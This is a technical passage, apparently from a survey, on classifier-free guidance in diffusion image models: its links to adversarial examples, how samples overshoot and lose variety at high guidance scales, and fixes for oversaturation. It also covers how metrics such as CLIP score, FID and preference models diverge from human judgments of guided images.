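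Ho and Salimans also argue that CFG's steps "do not resemble classifier gradients at all" and so cannot be an adversarial attack. Their argument depends on a mathematical property of gradients.

A gradient field is like the slope of a landscape. The climbs and descents around any closed loop add up to zero, because the loop ends at the height where it began. Fields with this property are called conservative. The flow of water swirling around a drain is not conservative, because a loop that follows the current has a nonzero sum, so no landscape has that slope. The gradient of a classifier's log-probability is always conservative. A diffusion network, however, outputs one number per pixel, and nothing forces those numbers to form a gradient, so in general no classifier has a gradient that exactly matches the CFG direction.

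Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, trained a small diffusion network on handwritten digits and found that its output was not a gradient field. A gradient field sums to zero around any closed loop, but the network's output did not, including around loops that stay among typical noisy images. Pairs of partial derivatives that must be equal in a gradient field also differed. The network still generated digits well.

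But much less follows from this than Ho and Salimans suggest. The true score is a gradient, so any rotational part in the network's output is an error. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) shows that the squared training error is the error of the gradient part plus the size of the rotational part, and that training reduces both. In *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026), which used physics data, the rotational part of a trained network was small, and orders of magnitude below that of an untrained one. If training removed it completely, CFG would be exactly classifier guidance with the implicit classifier, as Ho and Salimans point out. So if the rotational part were what kept CFG from being an attack on a classifier, improving the network could turn CFG into one, which would be strange.

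One can also build the network so that its output is always a gradient. Salimans and Ho (2021), in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, found that such networks can perform as well as unconstrained ones of comparable structure. CFG with such a network would follow a true classifier gradient at every step, and there is no obvious reason its images would be worse or more deceptive.

The swirl may not affect which images come out. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) compares two flawed score estimates with the same total error. When the error was pure swirl, the samples had the same distribution as with no error, because the swirl only moves probability around in circles. When the error was itself a gradient, the samples missed some clusters of the data. On small clothing images, the gradient part of the error had a rank correlation of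 0.97 with FID for the smallest network, compared with 0.76 for the total error. The theory assumes infinitely small steps and does not cover guidance specifically, and the paper cites one earlier study in which non-conservative networks did produce worse samples. Still, the swirl is a weak basis for a claim about adversarial examples if it barely changes the samples.

An attack doesn't need an exact gradient either. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) attacked one of their classifiers with the exact gradient and with an approximation that skips part of the computation. Its accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one.

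Zhao and Schwing's experiments also contradict the claim that there is no resemblance. On one-dimensional data with two classes, CFG at a high scale bent the paths from noise to sample away from the boundary between the classes, just as classifier guidance did. On a two-dimensional dataset with tangled branches, a moderate scale brought samples closer to the real data. For one of the two classes, the average distance to the nearest real point (in units of 10⁻⁵) fell from 5.95 at γ = 1 to 5.31 at γ = 2, then rose to 11.7 at γ = 4. So CFG is best understood as optimization against a learned evaluator that is part of the generator.

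### Attacks on generative classifiers

A generative classifier should be harder to exploit because it has to model the whole image. An ordinary discriminative classifier can rely on any pattern that correlates with the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use the example of a dataset of faces with very few blond men. A network trained to recognize blond hair can get most of the answers right by recognizing men. Its loss on the faces it gets right is then nearly flat, so training does little more to teach it about hair.

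Li and colleagues classify an image by adding noise to it, having a diffusion model predict that noise under each possible label, and choosing the label with the smallest prediction error. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, this method was 90.8% accurate, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary classifier. On the hardest group of faces, it scored 69.4%, compared with 50.5%, although an ordinary classifier trained on rebalanced data reached 68.9%. These tests used unfamiliar images, not deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues note that robustness to attacks has not carried over to unfamiliar images in the past, and there is no reason to assume that robustness to unfamiliar images carries over to attacks.

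*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results under attack. Its classifier, built from a diffusion model, correctly labeled 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images. When an attack used the classifier's own gradient to change each color value by at most 8 out of 255, accuracy fell to 0.00% on the 216 images tested, so modeling the whole image does not by itself make a classifier robust.

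Chen and colleagues got much better results on the same dataset with the method of comparing prediction errors.

| Classifier | Clean | Up to 8/255 per value | Total change up to 0.5 | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Comparing prediction errors | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| The same, after adjusting the image | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
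| Adversarially trained on 8/255 attacks | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |

The attacks in the third column of numbers are limited by the length of the whole change, treated as a vector. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.5 is only about 2.3 gray levels per value, so these attacks are weaker than those at 8/255. In the last column, adversarial training gave almost no protection against warping, which was not part of the training, while the diffusion classifier, which had not trained on any attacks, was unaffected. This matters for guidance because a guided sampler can change an image in any way, so protection against one kind of change is of little use.

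Zimmermann and colleagues computed the probability of an image by following a single deterministic path from the image to noise. Chen and colleagues averaged prediction errors over random noise at many strengths, which probably explains much of the gap. In a second paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved that this averaging limits how fast the rating can change as the image changes, even if the network itself is not smooth. For example, averaging over noise much wider than the fast ripple that Sahu and colleagues added to a classifier would smooth the ripple away. Chen, Dong and colleagues guaranteed that a version designed for noisy images would classify 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after any change of length up to 0.5, whatever attack produced it.

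Other figures deserve more caution. The 75.67% in the table depends on first nudging the image towards higher probability under the generator. This resembles "purification", which cleans an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which the accuracy of purified classifiers fell to 16.8% once the attack controlled for randomness. Chen and colleagues checked their own method for this problem, but could run the exact attack only on a version with one nudging step instead of five. They also report 100% accuracy for an ideal diffusion model, but that model fits the test images perfectly. It can therefore recognize an attacked image by its closeness to the original, which no real classifier could do.

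### What CFG takes from the implicit classifier

These attacks computed a rating and then worked backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects it. CFG instead subtracts one network output from another, and none of the attacks moved an image along the resulting direction.

That may matter more than whether the classifier is generative. Training controls an ordinary classifier's probabilities but not their slopes. A diffusion network's output is itself an estimate of a slope, and the training loss directly penalizes errors in it. A CFG sampler uses only these outputs, so it relies on quantities that the loss controlled, at least on images like the noisy photographs used in training. An attacker who differentiates through the network uses its derivatives, which the loss never controlled. This argument is plausible but would need an experiment to confirm it.

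Subtracting the unconditional prediction from the conditional one can amplify their errors. If each prediction is off by 1 unit, in unrelated directions, the error of the guided prediction is √((1 + w)² + w²), which is 1.3 units at w = 0.3 and 5 units at w = 3. A single network makes both predictions, so their errors are probably similar and partly cancel. If they were identical, the error would stay at 1 unit for every w. The cancellation is least certain for images unlike any the network trained on, and a large w pushes samples towards such images.

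## What raising the guidance scale does to the samples

At high guidance scales, images tend to have garish colors, simple compositions and little variety. One possible cause is errors in the estimated scores, which guidance multiplies. Even a sampler with perfect scores would have problems, because the input that an evaluator rates highest is often not a typical member of its class, and CFG does not sample from the tilted distribution that motivates it.

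In a real image generator, all of these causes act at once. A one-dimensional example with exact scores removes the learning errors, which makes the other causes easier to see.

### Guidance with perfect scores

Suppose the condition c is a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the "image" x is c plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Then p(x|c) is Gaussian with mean c and variance 1, and p(x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

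On average, half of any x is noise. Given x, the condition is therefore Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, and the evaluator's rating is

log p(c|x) = −(x − 2c)²/4 + constant,

which peaks at x = 2c. If c = 2, about two thirds of real samples lie between 1 and 3, but the highest rating goes to x = 4. This rating is correct. An x of 4 is the best possible evidence for c = 2, even though c = 2 rarely produces it.

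The tilted distribution is a compromise between typical samples and highly rated ones. The logarithm of p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) is

−γ(x − c)²/2 − (1 − γ)x²/4 = −(γ + 1)x²/4 + γcx + constant,

which belongs to a Gaussian with mean 2γc/(γ + 1) and variance 2/(γ + 1). As γ grows, the mean moves from c towards 2c but never reaches it.

To see what CFG does instead, add noise of variance t. The conditional distribution becomes a Gaussian with mean c and variance 1 + t, and the unconditional one a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 + t. A deterministic sampler moves x from a large t down to t = 0 along

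dx/dt = ½ · [γ(x − c)/(1 + t) − (γ − 1)x/(2 + t)].

The equation is linear in x, so an integrating factor solves it. With h(t) = (1 + t)^(γ/2) · (2 + t)^((1−γ)/2), a sample that starts at x_T ends at

x₀ = h(0) · [x_T/h(T) + (γc/2) · ∫₀ᵀ ds/((1 + s)h(s))].

For large T, the starting point x_T has a variance of about T and h(T) is close to √T, so x_T/h(T) is roughly a standard Gaussian. The variance of x₀ is therefore h(0)² = 2^(1−γ). Substituting v = 1/√(1 + s) in the integral gives the mean:

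γc · 2^((1−γ)/2) · ∫₀¹ (1 + v²)^((γ−1)/2) dv.

At γ = 3 the integral is 4/3, so the mean is 3c · ½ · 4/3 = 2c. At γ = 5 the integral is 28/15, so the mean is 5c · ¼ · 28/15 ≈ 2.33c.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved this example for c = 0, where all the means are zero and only the variances differ. They found the same variance for the deterministic sampler, 2^(1−γ), and a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) for a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Changing c doesn't affect either variance, and the method above gives the noisy sampler a mean of (2 − 2^(1−γ))c. The table shows the mean and variance in each case.

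| γ | Tilted distribution | CFG with fresh noise | Deterministic CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, 1 | c, 1 | c, 1 |
| 3 | 1.5c, 0.5 | 1.75c, 0.39 | 2c, 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.67c, 0.33 | 1.94c, 0.22 | 2.33c, 0.06 |
| 7 | 1.75c, 0.25 | 1.98c, 0.15 | 2.4c, 0.02 |

Both versions of CFG push samples further than the tilted distribution does and make them vary less. From γ = 3, the deterministic version goes past the evaluator's peak at 2c. At γ = 5, its typical sample is much less realistic than the tilted distribution's but rated no higher. The two means, 2.33c and 1.67c, are equally far from the peak, so the evaluator rates them equally. But for c = 2, real samples are about 14 times less likely to fall near 2.33c than near 1.67c.

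CFG overshoots because it adds noise to p(x|c) and p(x) separately and then tilts. To sample from the tilted distribution, it would have to tilt the clean distribution first and then add noise. The two orders give different distributions at every noise level above zero. When the noise is very high, the best guess at the clean number is c with the condition and 0 without it, so the guided guess is γc. At γ = 5, the average sample is near 4.5c when the noise variance is 10, 3.1c when it is 1, and 2.33c at the end of sampling. Adding noise to the tilted distribution would keep the average at 1.67c throughout.

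*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) identifies a case where the order does not matter. Masked diffusion models generate text by uncovering hidden tokens. If the text is a single token, it is either hidden or fully visible, with no noisy state in between, so CFG with exact scores samples from exactly the tilted distribution. With two tokens, one can be visible while the other is hidden, and CFG again fails to sample from the tilted distribution.

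Bradley and Nakkiran also gave a general description of CFG for samplers that add fresh noise. With infinitely small steps, CFG is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary denoising step for p(x|c), without guidance, and a step of Langevin dynamics on the noisy tilted distribution at a scale of 2γ − 1. A Langevin step is a small move along the distribution's score plus some fresh noise. Langevin dynamics would settle into the tilted distribution if it ran for long enough, but CFG takes only one step at each noise level.

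### Samples at the edge of a class

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which the evaluator gives every member of a class the same rating. The two classes lie on separate intervals, for example from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1, so every point between 1 and 2 belongs to the first class with certainty. The tilted distribution is then the class's own distribution at every scale, and guidance should change nothing.

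They proved that deterministic CFG nevertheless moves samples to the far edge of the class, close to 2 in this example, and that the samples gather more tightly there as the scale rises. This again happens because high noise blurs the two classes together. A noisy point far from the other class is then more likely to belong to the intended class than one near it, so guidance pushes samples outwards. At large scales, they overshoot the edge and return to it as the noise fades. By the time the rating is flat, they are already at the outer end of the class.

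Gaussian classes centered at 1 and −1 have no edge where samples would stop. Chidambaram and colleagues show that almost all samples then move outward at least as fast as √γ, up to a constant factor. The tilted distribution also moves outward, but only about as fast as log γ. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the same two classes to show why a confident rating can mean little. A point at 1,000 almost certainly belongs to the first class, but it looks nothing like a sample from it.

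Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that for any average score error, however small, there are two classes and a pair of slightly wrong score estimates for which CFG puts nearly all samples outside the data at a large enough scale. The proof constructs one such case, so it does not show that every small error has this effect. In the construction, the estimated scores are exact up to a point well outside the data and wrong beyond it. This error adds very little to the training loss because noisy training examples almost never lie that far out, but guided samples do go that far and then get stuck there.

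The scale in the proof is also unrealistically large. The samples stop at ln(γ − 1)/32 and the data end at 2, so γ has to exceed e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷, for the samples to go past the data. Chidambaram and colleagues did not try to find the smallest scale that works. The theorem is useful because it shows how guidance moves samples to regions where nothing in training kept the network accurate.

In their experiments with a network trained on handwritten digits, samples at high scales also swung outwards and returned. The best-looking digits came from γ = 4, the largest scale they tried that did not cause this. On ImageNet, using Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance, they saw no such swing even at s = 25, and instead measured how far pixel values strayed outside the valid range. For tigers, s = 5 was the largest scale tested that kept every pixel in range, and it gave the best images.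 But killer whales and porcupines already had some out-of-range pixels at s = 5, and for basketballs the measure did not rise steadily with the scale. Choosing the largest scale that keeps pixels in range is therefore a rough rule of thumb at best.

With only two classes on a line, both are on the outside. Jin and colleagues extended the analysis to many Gaussian classes in many dimensions. They call a class a surface class if its mean is a corner of the shape that all the class means span. They proved that deterministic CFG moves every sample of a surface class further out than unguided sampling does from the same starting noise, and they argue that this doesn't happen to classes in the middle. Similarly, in the one-dimensional example, guidance doesn't move the mean at c = 0, the middle of the conditions, though it still shrinks the variance. But in a space with thousands of dimensions,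 nearly every class may be a surface class unless the class means are arranged in some special way, so classes in the middle could be rare in practice.

### Loss of variety

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula for the distribution that deterministic CFG samples from. Up to a constant, it is the tilted distribution multiplied by

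exp(−½γ(γ − 1) · ∫ g²(s) · ‖∇ log pₛ(Xₛ|c) − ∇ log pₛ(Xₛ)‖² ds).

Here Xₛ is the path through the noise levels that ends at the image, and g²(s) is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. Under the formula, an image is less likely if its path passes through regions where the conditional and unconditional scores differ greatly.

They checked the formula on ten points evenly spaced around a circle, with a condition that makes four neighboring points twice as likely as the other six. The evaluator rates these four points equally, so the tilted distribution gives them equal probability at every scale, but CFG does not. In 200,000 samples at γ = 3, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common. This fell to 37% at γ = 5 and 10% at γ = 9, where the two points at the ends of the group had nearly disappeared. The formula predicted these distributions to within about 2%.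 The scores were exact, so neither the evaluator nor a learning error can explain the lost variety.

This is a small case of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of output it should. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved deterministic CFG for a model in which the images for one prompt form several Gaussian clusters at equal distances from a center, and the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian around that center. In this model, guidance moves the clusters γ times as far from the center, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes them. It also favors outputs close to the image that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero. But this concentration has a limit that does not depend on γ, so some variety remains at any guidance scale.

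That seems to contradict the one-dimensional example, where the variance 2^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as γ grows, but the two results rest on different assumptions about the unconditional distribution. If the conditional variance is a and the unconditional variance is b, the solution above gives deterministic CFG a variance of a · (a/b)^(γ−1). With a = 1 and b = 2 that is 2^(1−γ), but with a = b it stays at a for every γ. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the unconditional distribution is no wider than a single cluster, which they concede is unrealistic, so their limit may be too optimistic.

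Researchers tested a real generator, the text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, on prompts whose unguided images split about evenly between two outcomes, such as a subject facing left or right. They approximated the zero-noise image by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise. Across 512 starting noises per prompt, the outcome shown in that image became more common as the guidance scale γ rose, but the other outcome did not vanish.

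Loss of variety is harder to measure when the images are also degrading. Jiang and Ma generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. The score fell from 6.5 at γ = 3 to 5.2 at γ = 11, then rose to 5.7 at γ = 23. They attribute the rise to distorted colors and broken structures, which make the images differ without adding meaningful variety.

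### Guidance at some noise levels only

If the overshoot begins at high noise, one remedy is to leave guidance off until the noise has fallen. In the one-dimensional example at γ = 5, guiding only when the noise variance is below 1 gives a mean of 1.51c and a variance of 0.32. These are close to the tilted distribution's mean of 1.67c and variance of 0.33, whereas guiding at every noise level gave 2.33c and 0.06.

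In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) first tested guidance over a limited range of noise levels on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks and exact scores. Guidance at γ = 6 throughout sampling almost eliminated one peak. Switching it off at high noise brought the peak back, while switching it off at low noise made little difference except to save computation. They then searched for the best interval and scale for three image generators on 512-pixel ImageNet.

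| Generator | FID, guidance throughout | Best γ | FID, limited interval | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.4 | 1.68 | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.2 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 |

The best setting for EDM2-XXL used guidance in only 6 of 32 steps. The interval was tuned on FID, so some of the gain could reflect that metric's quirks. But the equivalent distance computed with DINOv2, a network trained without class labels, also fell, from 33.1 to 29.2, with an interval tuned for that measure. Recall improved while precision hardly changed, so most of the benefit was recovered variety, as one would expect if guidance at high noise harms samples by reducing the possible compositions to a few templates.

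The interval also permits higher scales, within limits. Jiang and Ma compared schedules on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that interval guidance did worse than constant guidance at high scales. At a nominal γ of 23, interval guidance had an average ImageReward rating of −0.99 and an FID of 111, compared with −0.33 and 82 for constant guidance. (They computed FID from only 1,000 images, so these values can't be compared with those in the table.) However, they kept the total amount of guidance equal, which meant a scale of about 38 inside the interval. They also used one fixed interval and only eight steps. Their result is mainly evidence against moving all the guidance removed from the early steps into the middle ones.

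Their own schedule changes the scale gradually. It gives the most guidance at middle noise levels and less at low noise, where a fixed error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the score. At the same nominal scale, this schedule reached a rating of 0.03 and an FID of 75.

### Oversaturation

Guidance can push colors out of range because it extrapolates the estimate of the clean image. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) split the difference between the clean estimates with and without the condition into a part parallel to the conditional estimate and a part orthogonal to it. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, they traced most of the problem to the parallel part. Adding this part only scales the conditional estimate, much like turning up the contrast.

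For example, a two-pixel image with values between −1 and 1 might have a clean estimate of (0.8, 0.4) with the condition and (0.5, 0.4) without it. The difference, (0.3, 0), splits into a part parallel to the conditional estimate, (0.24, 0.12), and a part orthogonal to it, (0.06, −0.12). At γ = 4, CFG adds three times the difference to the conditional estimate and gets (1.7, 0.4), which is well out of range. Adding three times only the orthogonal part gives (0.98, 0.04), which stays in range and still increases the contrast between the two pixels.

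When Sadat and colleagues applied the two parts of the guidance update separately, the parallel part raised saturation and did little else, while the orthogonal part improved the images. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks or removes the parallel part. It also caps the size of each update and subtracts some of the previous updates.

| Generator | γ | FID, CFG | FID, APG | Recall, CFG | Recall, APG | Saturation, CFG | Saturation, APG |
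|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 | 6.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 | 9.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 | 22.21 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 | 25.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Precision stayed about the same. Sadat and colleagues found that capping the size of the push improved both FID and recall, so removing the parallel part does not account for all of the gains. Lower saturation is not always better. In Jiang and Ma's tests, real photographs had an average saturation of 0.33, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 images had 0.21 at γ = 3 and 0.47 at γ = 23. Raising the scale to a moderate level therefore brought saturation closer to that of photographs, and only a high scale exceeded it.

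Jin and colleagues found a similar cause in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates a compressed "latent" image that a decoder turns into pixels. The latent vectors grew longer as the scale rose, and longer vectors decoded into more saturated images. To counter this, they rotate the clean estimate away from the unconditional one, by at most 60 degrees, instead of extrapolating. They compared the methods by average ImageReward rating on COCO prompts, with ten sampling steps.

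| Method | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 6 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 0.711 | 0.835 | 0.586 | −0.142 | −0.659 |
| APG | 0.651 | 0.910 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.691 |
| Rotation | 0.727 | 0.928 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.940 |

At γ = 2 the three methods are close. At γ = 15, CFG has collapsed while the other two still do well. Much of the damage at high scales therefore comes from how CFG applies the push, not from the preference for the caption itself. ImageReward has errors, but none of the methods used it to steer. Removing the limit on the turn lowered the rating at γ = 8 from 0.970 to −0.782. Because there were so few sampling steps, some of the collapse may also come from steps that are too large.

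### Guidance with a weaker version of the same model

At low scales, guidance must be compensating for errors in the network or the sampler. With exact scores, unguided sampling would reproduce the real distribution, and guidance could only make FID worse. Yet a little guidance often improves FID a lot, as it did in Ho and Salimans's sweep.

Bradley and Nakkiran show how this can happen with a small network trained on a one-dimensional distribution with one dominant cluster and several minor ones. The network's scores were accurate near the dominant cluster and poor elsewhere, so unguided samples often differed from those drawn with exact scores. At γ = 3, samples drawn with either set of scores stayed close to the dominant cluster, and the difference shrank. Guidance kept the samples away from the places where the learned scores were wrong, without correcting those scores, but it also kept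 them away from the minor clusters. In tests with Stable Diffusion XL, extra Langevin steps sometimes gave good images without guidance, which suggests that some of the errors that guidance fixes come from sampling.

Autoguidance makes deliberate use of this. It replaces the unconditional prediction with that of a weaker version of the same model, such as a smaller or less trained one. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) writes the result as

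v_s + (γ − 1) · (v_s − v_w),

where v_s and v_w are the velocities that the strong and weak models predict. If both receive the same label, their difference is no longer the gradient of a classifier for that label. It points towards images that the strong model finds more probable than the weak one does. The implicit evaluator therefore rates how well an image avoids the weak model's mistakes, and this helps to the extent that the strong model makes the same mistakes in a milder form.

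Autoguidance still oversaturates images. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* reports that this begins at a scale of about 2, and that the part of the push parallel to the clean estimate is 50–60% as long as the whole push. With a projection like that of Sadat and colleagues, the scale could rise to between 2.5 and 3 before colors degraded. Extrapolating from one prediction through another is therefore enough to cause oversaturation, even without a preference for a class or caption.

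## When learned metrics and people disagree about guided images

In most of the tests of high guidance scales described so far, networks rated the images. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) also asked people to judge them, and their ranking was the reverse of the network's.

### CLIP as guide and judge

GLIDE is a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. It makes a 64 by 64 pixel image, which another diffusion model enlarges to 256 by 256. Nichol and colleagues compared CFG with CLIP guidance, which is classifier guidance with CLIP in place of the classifier. The sampler follows the gradient of the dot product between CLIP's vectors for the noisy image and the caption, instead of the gradient of log p(y|xₜ), so it can steer towards any caption. Nichol and colleagues trained a new CLIP on noisy images for this, as Dhariwal and Nichol had done with their classifier.

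Nichol and colleagues generated images for COCO captions at a range of guidance scales and scored them with a public CLIP model that had not been used in sampling. Classifier-free guidance gave the better trade-off between FID and Inception Score, and between precision and recall. But CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further at a given FID. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used for scoring.

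To check, they showed people pairs of images and asked which one looked more photorealistic or which one matched the caption better. A tie counted as half a win for each side. They first used these comparisons to find the best scale for each method, which was s = 2 for CLIP guidance and γ = 3 for CFG. Then they collected 1,000 comparisons per question and converted them into Elo ratings, where a lead of d points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

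| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| CFG | 82.7 | 110.9 |

In human evaluations, CFG leads CLIP guidance by 155.9 Elo points on photorealism and 81.6 on caption match, which correspond to win rates of about 71% and 62%. The CLIP score is supposed to measure caption match, but here it ranked the two methods incorrectly on it.

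CLIP guidance beat unguided sampling on caption match by 135.5 points, a win rate of about 69%, so its higher CLIP score reflected a real improvement but exaggerated its size. On photorealism, it won only about 52% of the time, which could be chance.

CLIP's training explains the difference between the two questions. It rewards CLIP for telling which caption belongs to which image, and an image of a dog with a misshapen leg still belongs with "a dog on a beach". Another comparison in the same paper shows a similar pattern when CLIP only selects images, without any gradients. GLIDE with CFG beat DALL-E, an earlier text-to-image model, in 80% of comparisons on caption match and 84% on photorealism. When Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to select the best of DALL-E's images, GLIDE's win rate fell to 69% on caption match but was 87% on photorealism, so selection had made DALL-E's images match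 their captions better without making them more realistic.

The human votes show that the CLIP score ranked the two methods wrongly, but not why. CLIP guidance may have added faint patterns that only a network responds to, as in a standard adversarial attack. It may also have added visible features that go with the caption in CLIP's training data but look crude to people. The paper reports no test to separate these explanations. The comparison was also imperfect because CLIP scored the 64-pixel images, while people saw the enlarged ones.

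### Why a different network was not enough

The CLIP models used for guidance and evaluation had different weights, sizes and input resolutions. But they shared a training objective, and the dataset used to train the public CLIP made up half of the guidance model's main training mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial examples for one network often work on another, even when they have different architectures and training data. An image that exploits a weakness of one CLIP model may therefore score highly on another.

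In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID without changing the generator, which helps show how far such errors carry over. For each of five datasets, they generated 250,000 images with a GAN, gave every image a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize FID. They then drew 50,000 images in proportion to the weights. To check whether these images were better, they computed the same distance with features from three other networks: ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier like Inception; SwAV, which learned from images without ImageNet's labels; and CLIP, which learned from captions. The table shows how much each distance fell.

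| Images | Inception (FID) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 66% | 37% | 13% | 4% |
| Cats | 63% | 42% | 9% | 11% |
| Cars | 63% | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Places | 72% | 39% | 17% | 11% |
| Dogs | 42% | 17% | 6% | 5% |

The selected images looked no better, even though FID fell by 60%, a drop that would normally count as a breakthrough. Among the faces, the images with the largest weights and those with the smallest had about the same mix of realistic pictures and obvious failures. Even so, more than half of the apparent gain on faces remained when it was measured with ResNet-50, but almost none remained with CLIP.

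The CLIP-based distance is sensitive to at least some visible differences in image quality. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two GANs whose images differed visibly in quality, the GANs' scores on this metric differed by about 40%.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut FID by about 10% just by choosing generated portraits so that Inception's most likely classes occurred as often as in real photographs. This works because Inception computes its class predictions from FID's features in a single linear step. ImageNet has no class for people, so Inception classifies a portrait by whatever else is in it, such as a bow tie or a seat belt. When the researchers mapped which parts of each generated portrait affected FID most, those parts usually lay outside the face.

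This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN trained with features from an ImageNet classifier, had about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, a GAN trained without them. People judged Projected FastGAN's faces to be worse, and they also scored worse on the CLIP-based distance. Training with the classifier probably led Projected FastGAN to reproduce the ImageNet-like details that FID measures.

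Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that using an ImageNet classifier during sampling could also distort FID. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance uses such a classifier. The effect may be smaller there, because matching the right class is part of the task of generating ImageNet images, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Whether a check is independent therefore depends on what the sampler optimized. CLIP was a good check on images selected with Inception but a poor one on images guided by another CLIP. A different architecture alone gives little protection, as ResNet-50 shows, while a different training objective and different labels give much more. Even if the sampler never uses the evaluator, researchers who choose the guidance scale or the method by its ratings are optimizing against it by hand.

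### Preference models and moderate guidance

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID fairly reliable for comparing settings of one generator, partly based on reports from people who had trained more than 10,000 models. The guidance scale of text-to-image models is an exception. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people typed a prompt, saw two generated images and clicked on the one they preferred. The images came from several generators at various guidance scales. For an early version of Stable Diffusion XL, users usually preferred images made at γ = 9 to those made at γ = 3, although higher scales worsen FID.

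People can agree with a reward model rather than with FID, which is relevant to the disagreement Lee and Kim found for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a separate test with nine generators and 100 COCO captions, Kirstain and colleagues found that generators ranked higher by FID tended to be ranked lower by human judges (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.900).

They used the clicks to train a preference model called PickScore. It is a CLIP network with further training on pairs of images. If the two images get ratings r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that a person will choose image 1 with probability

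exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

and training brings these predictions closer to the actual choices. PickScore's ranking of the nine generators had a correlation of 0.917 with the human one. On new pairs, it predicted the user's choice with an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for other people and 56.8% for random guessing. The other people were friends and colleagues of the researchers, who did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

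In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained HPS v2 the same way on 798,090 choices, most of them from paid annotators' rankings of four images at a time. Its scores matched annotators' choices on 83.3% of test pairs, while two annotators agreed with each other on 78.1%. The test images included output from five generators absent from the training data, so HPS v2 handled unfamiliar generators well.

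The metric had little chance to learn about unusual guidance scales because Wu and colleagues generated their Stable Diffusion images at a single scale, γ = 7.5. A model can predict people's choices among such images very accurately and still misjudge an image made at γ = 20.

### Ratings that keep rising with the scale

*Guidance Matters* (2026) tested preference models on images from Stable Diffusion XL at CFG scales (γ) from 5.5 to 20. HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIP scores generally rose with the scale, even when the images were visibly oversaturated or had other artifacts. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at γ = 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20.

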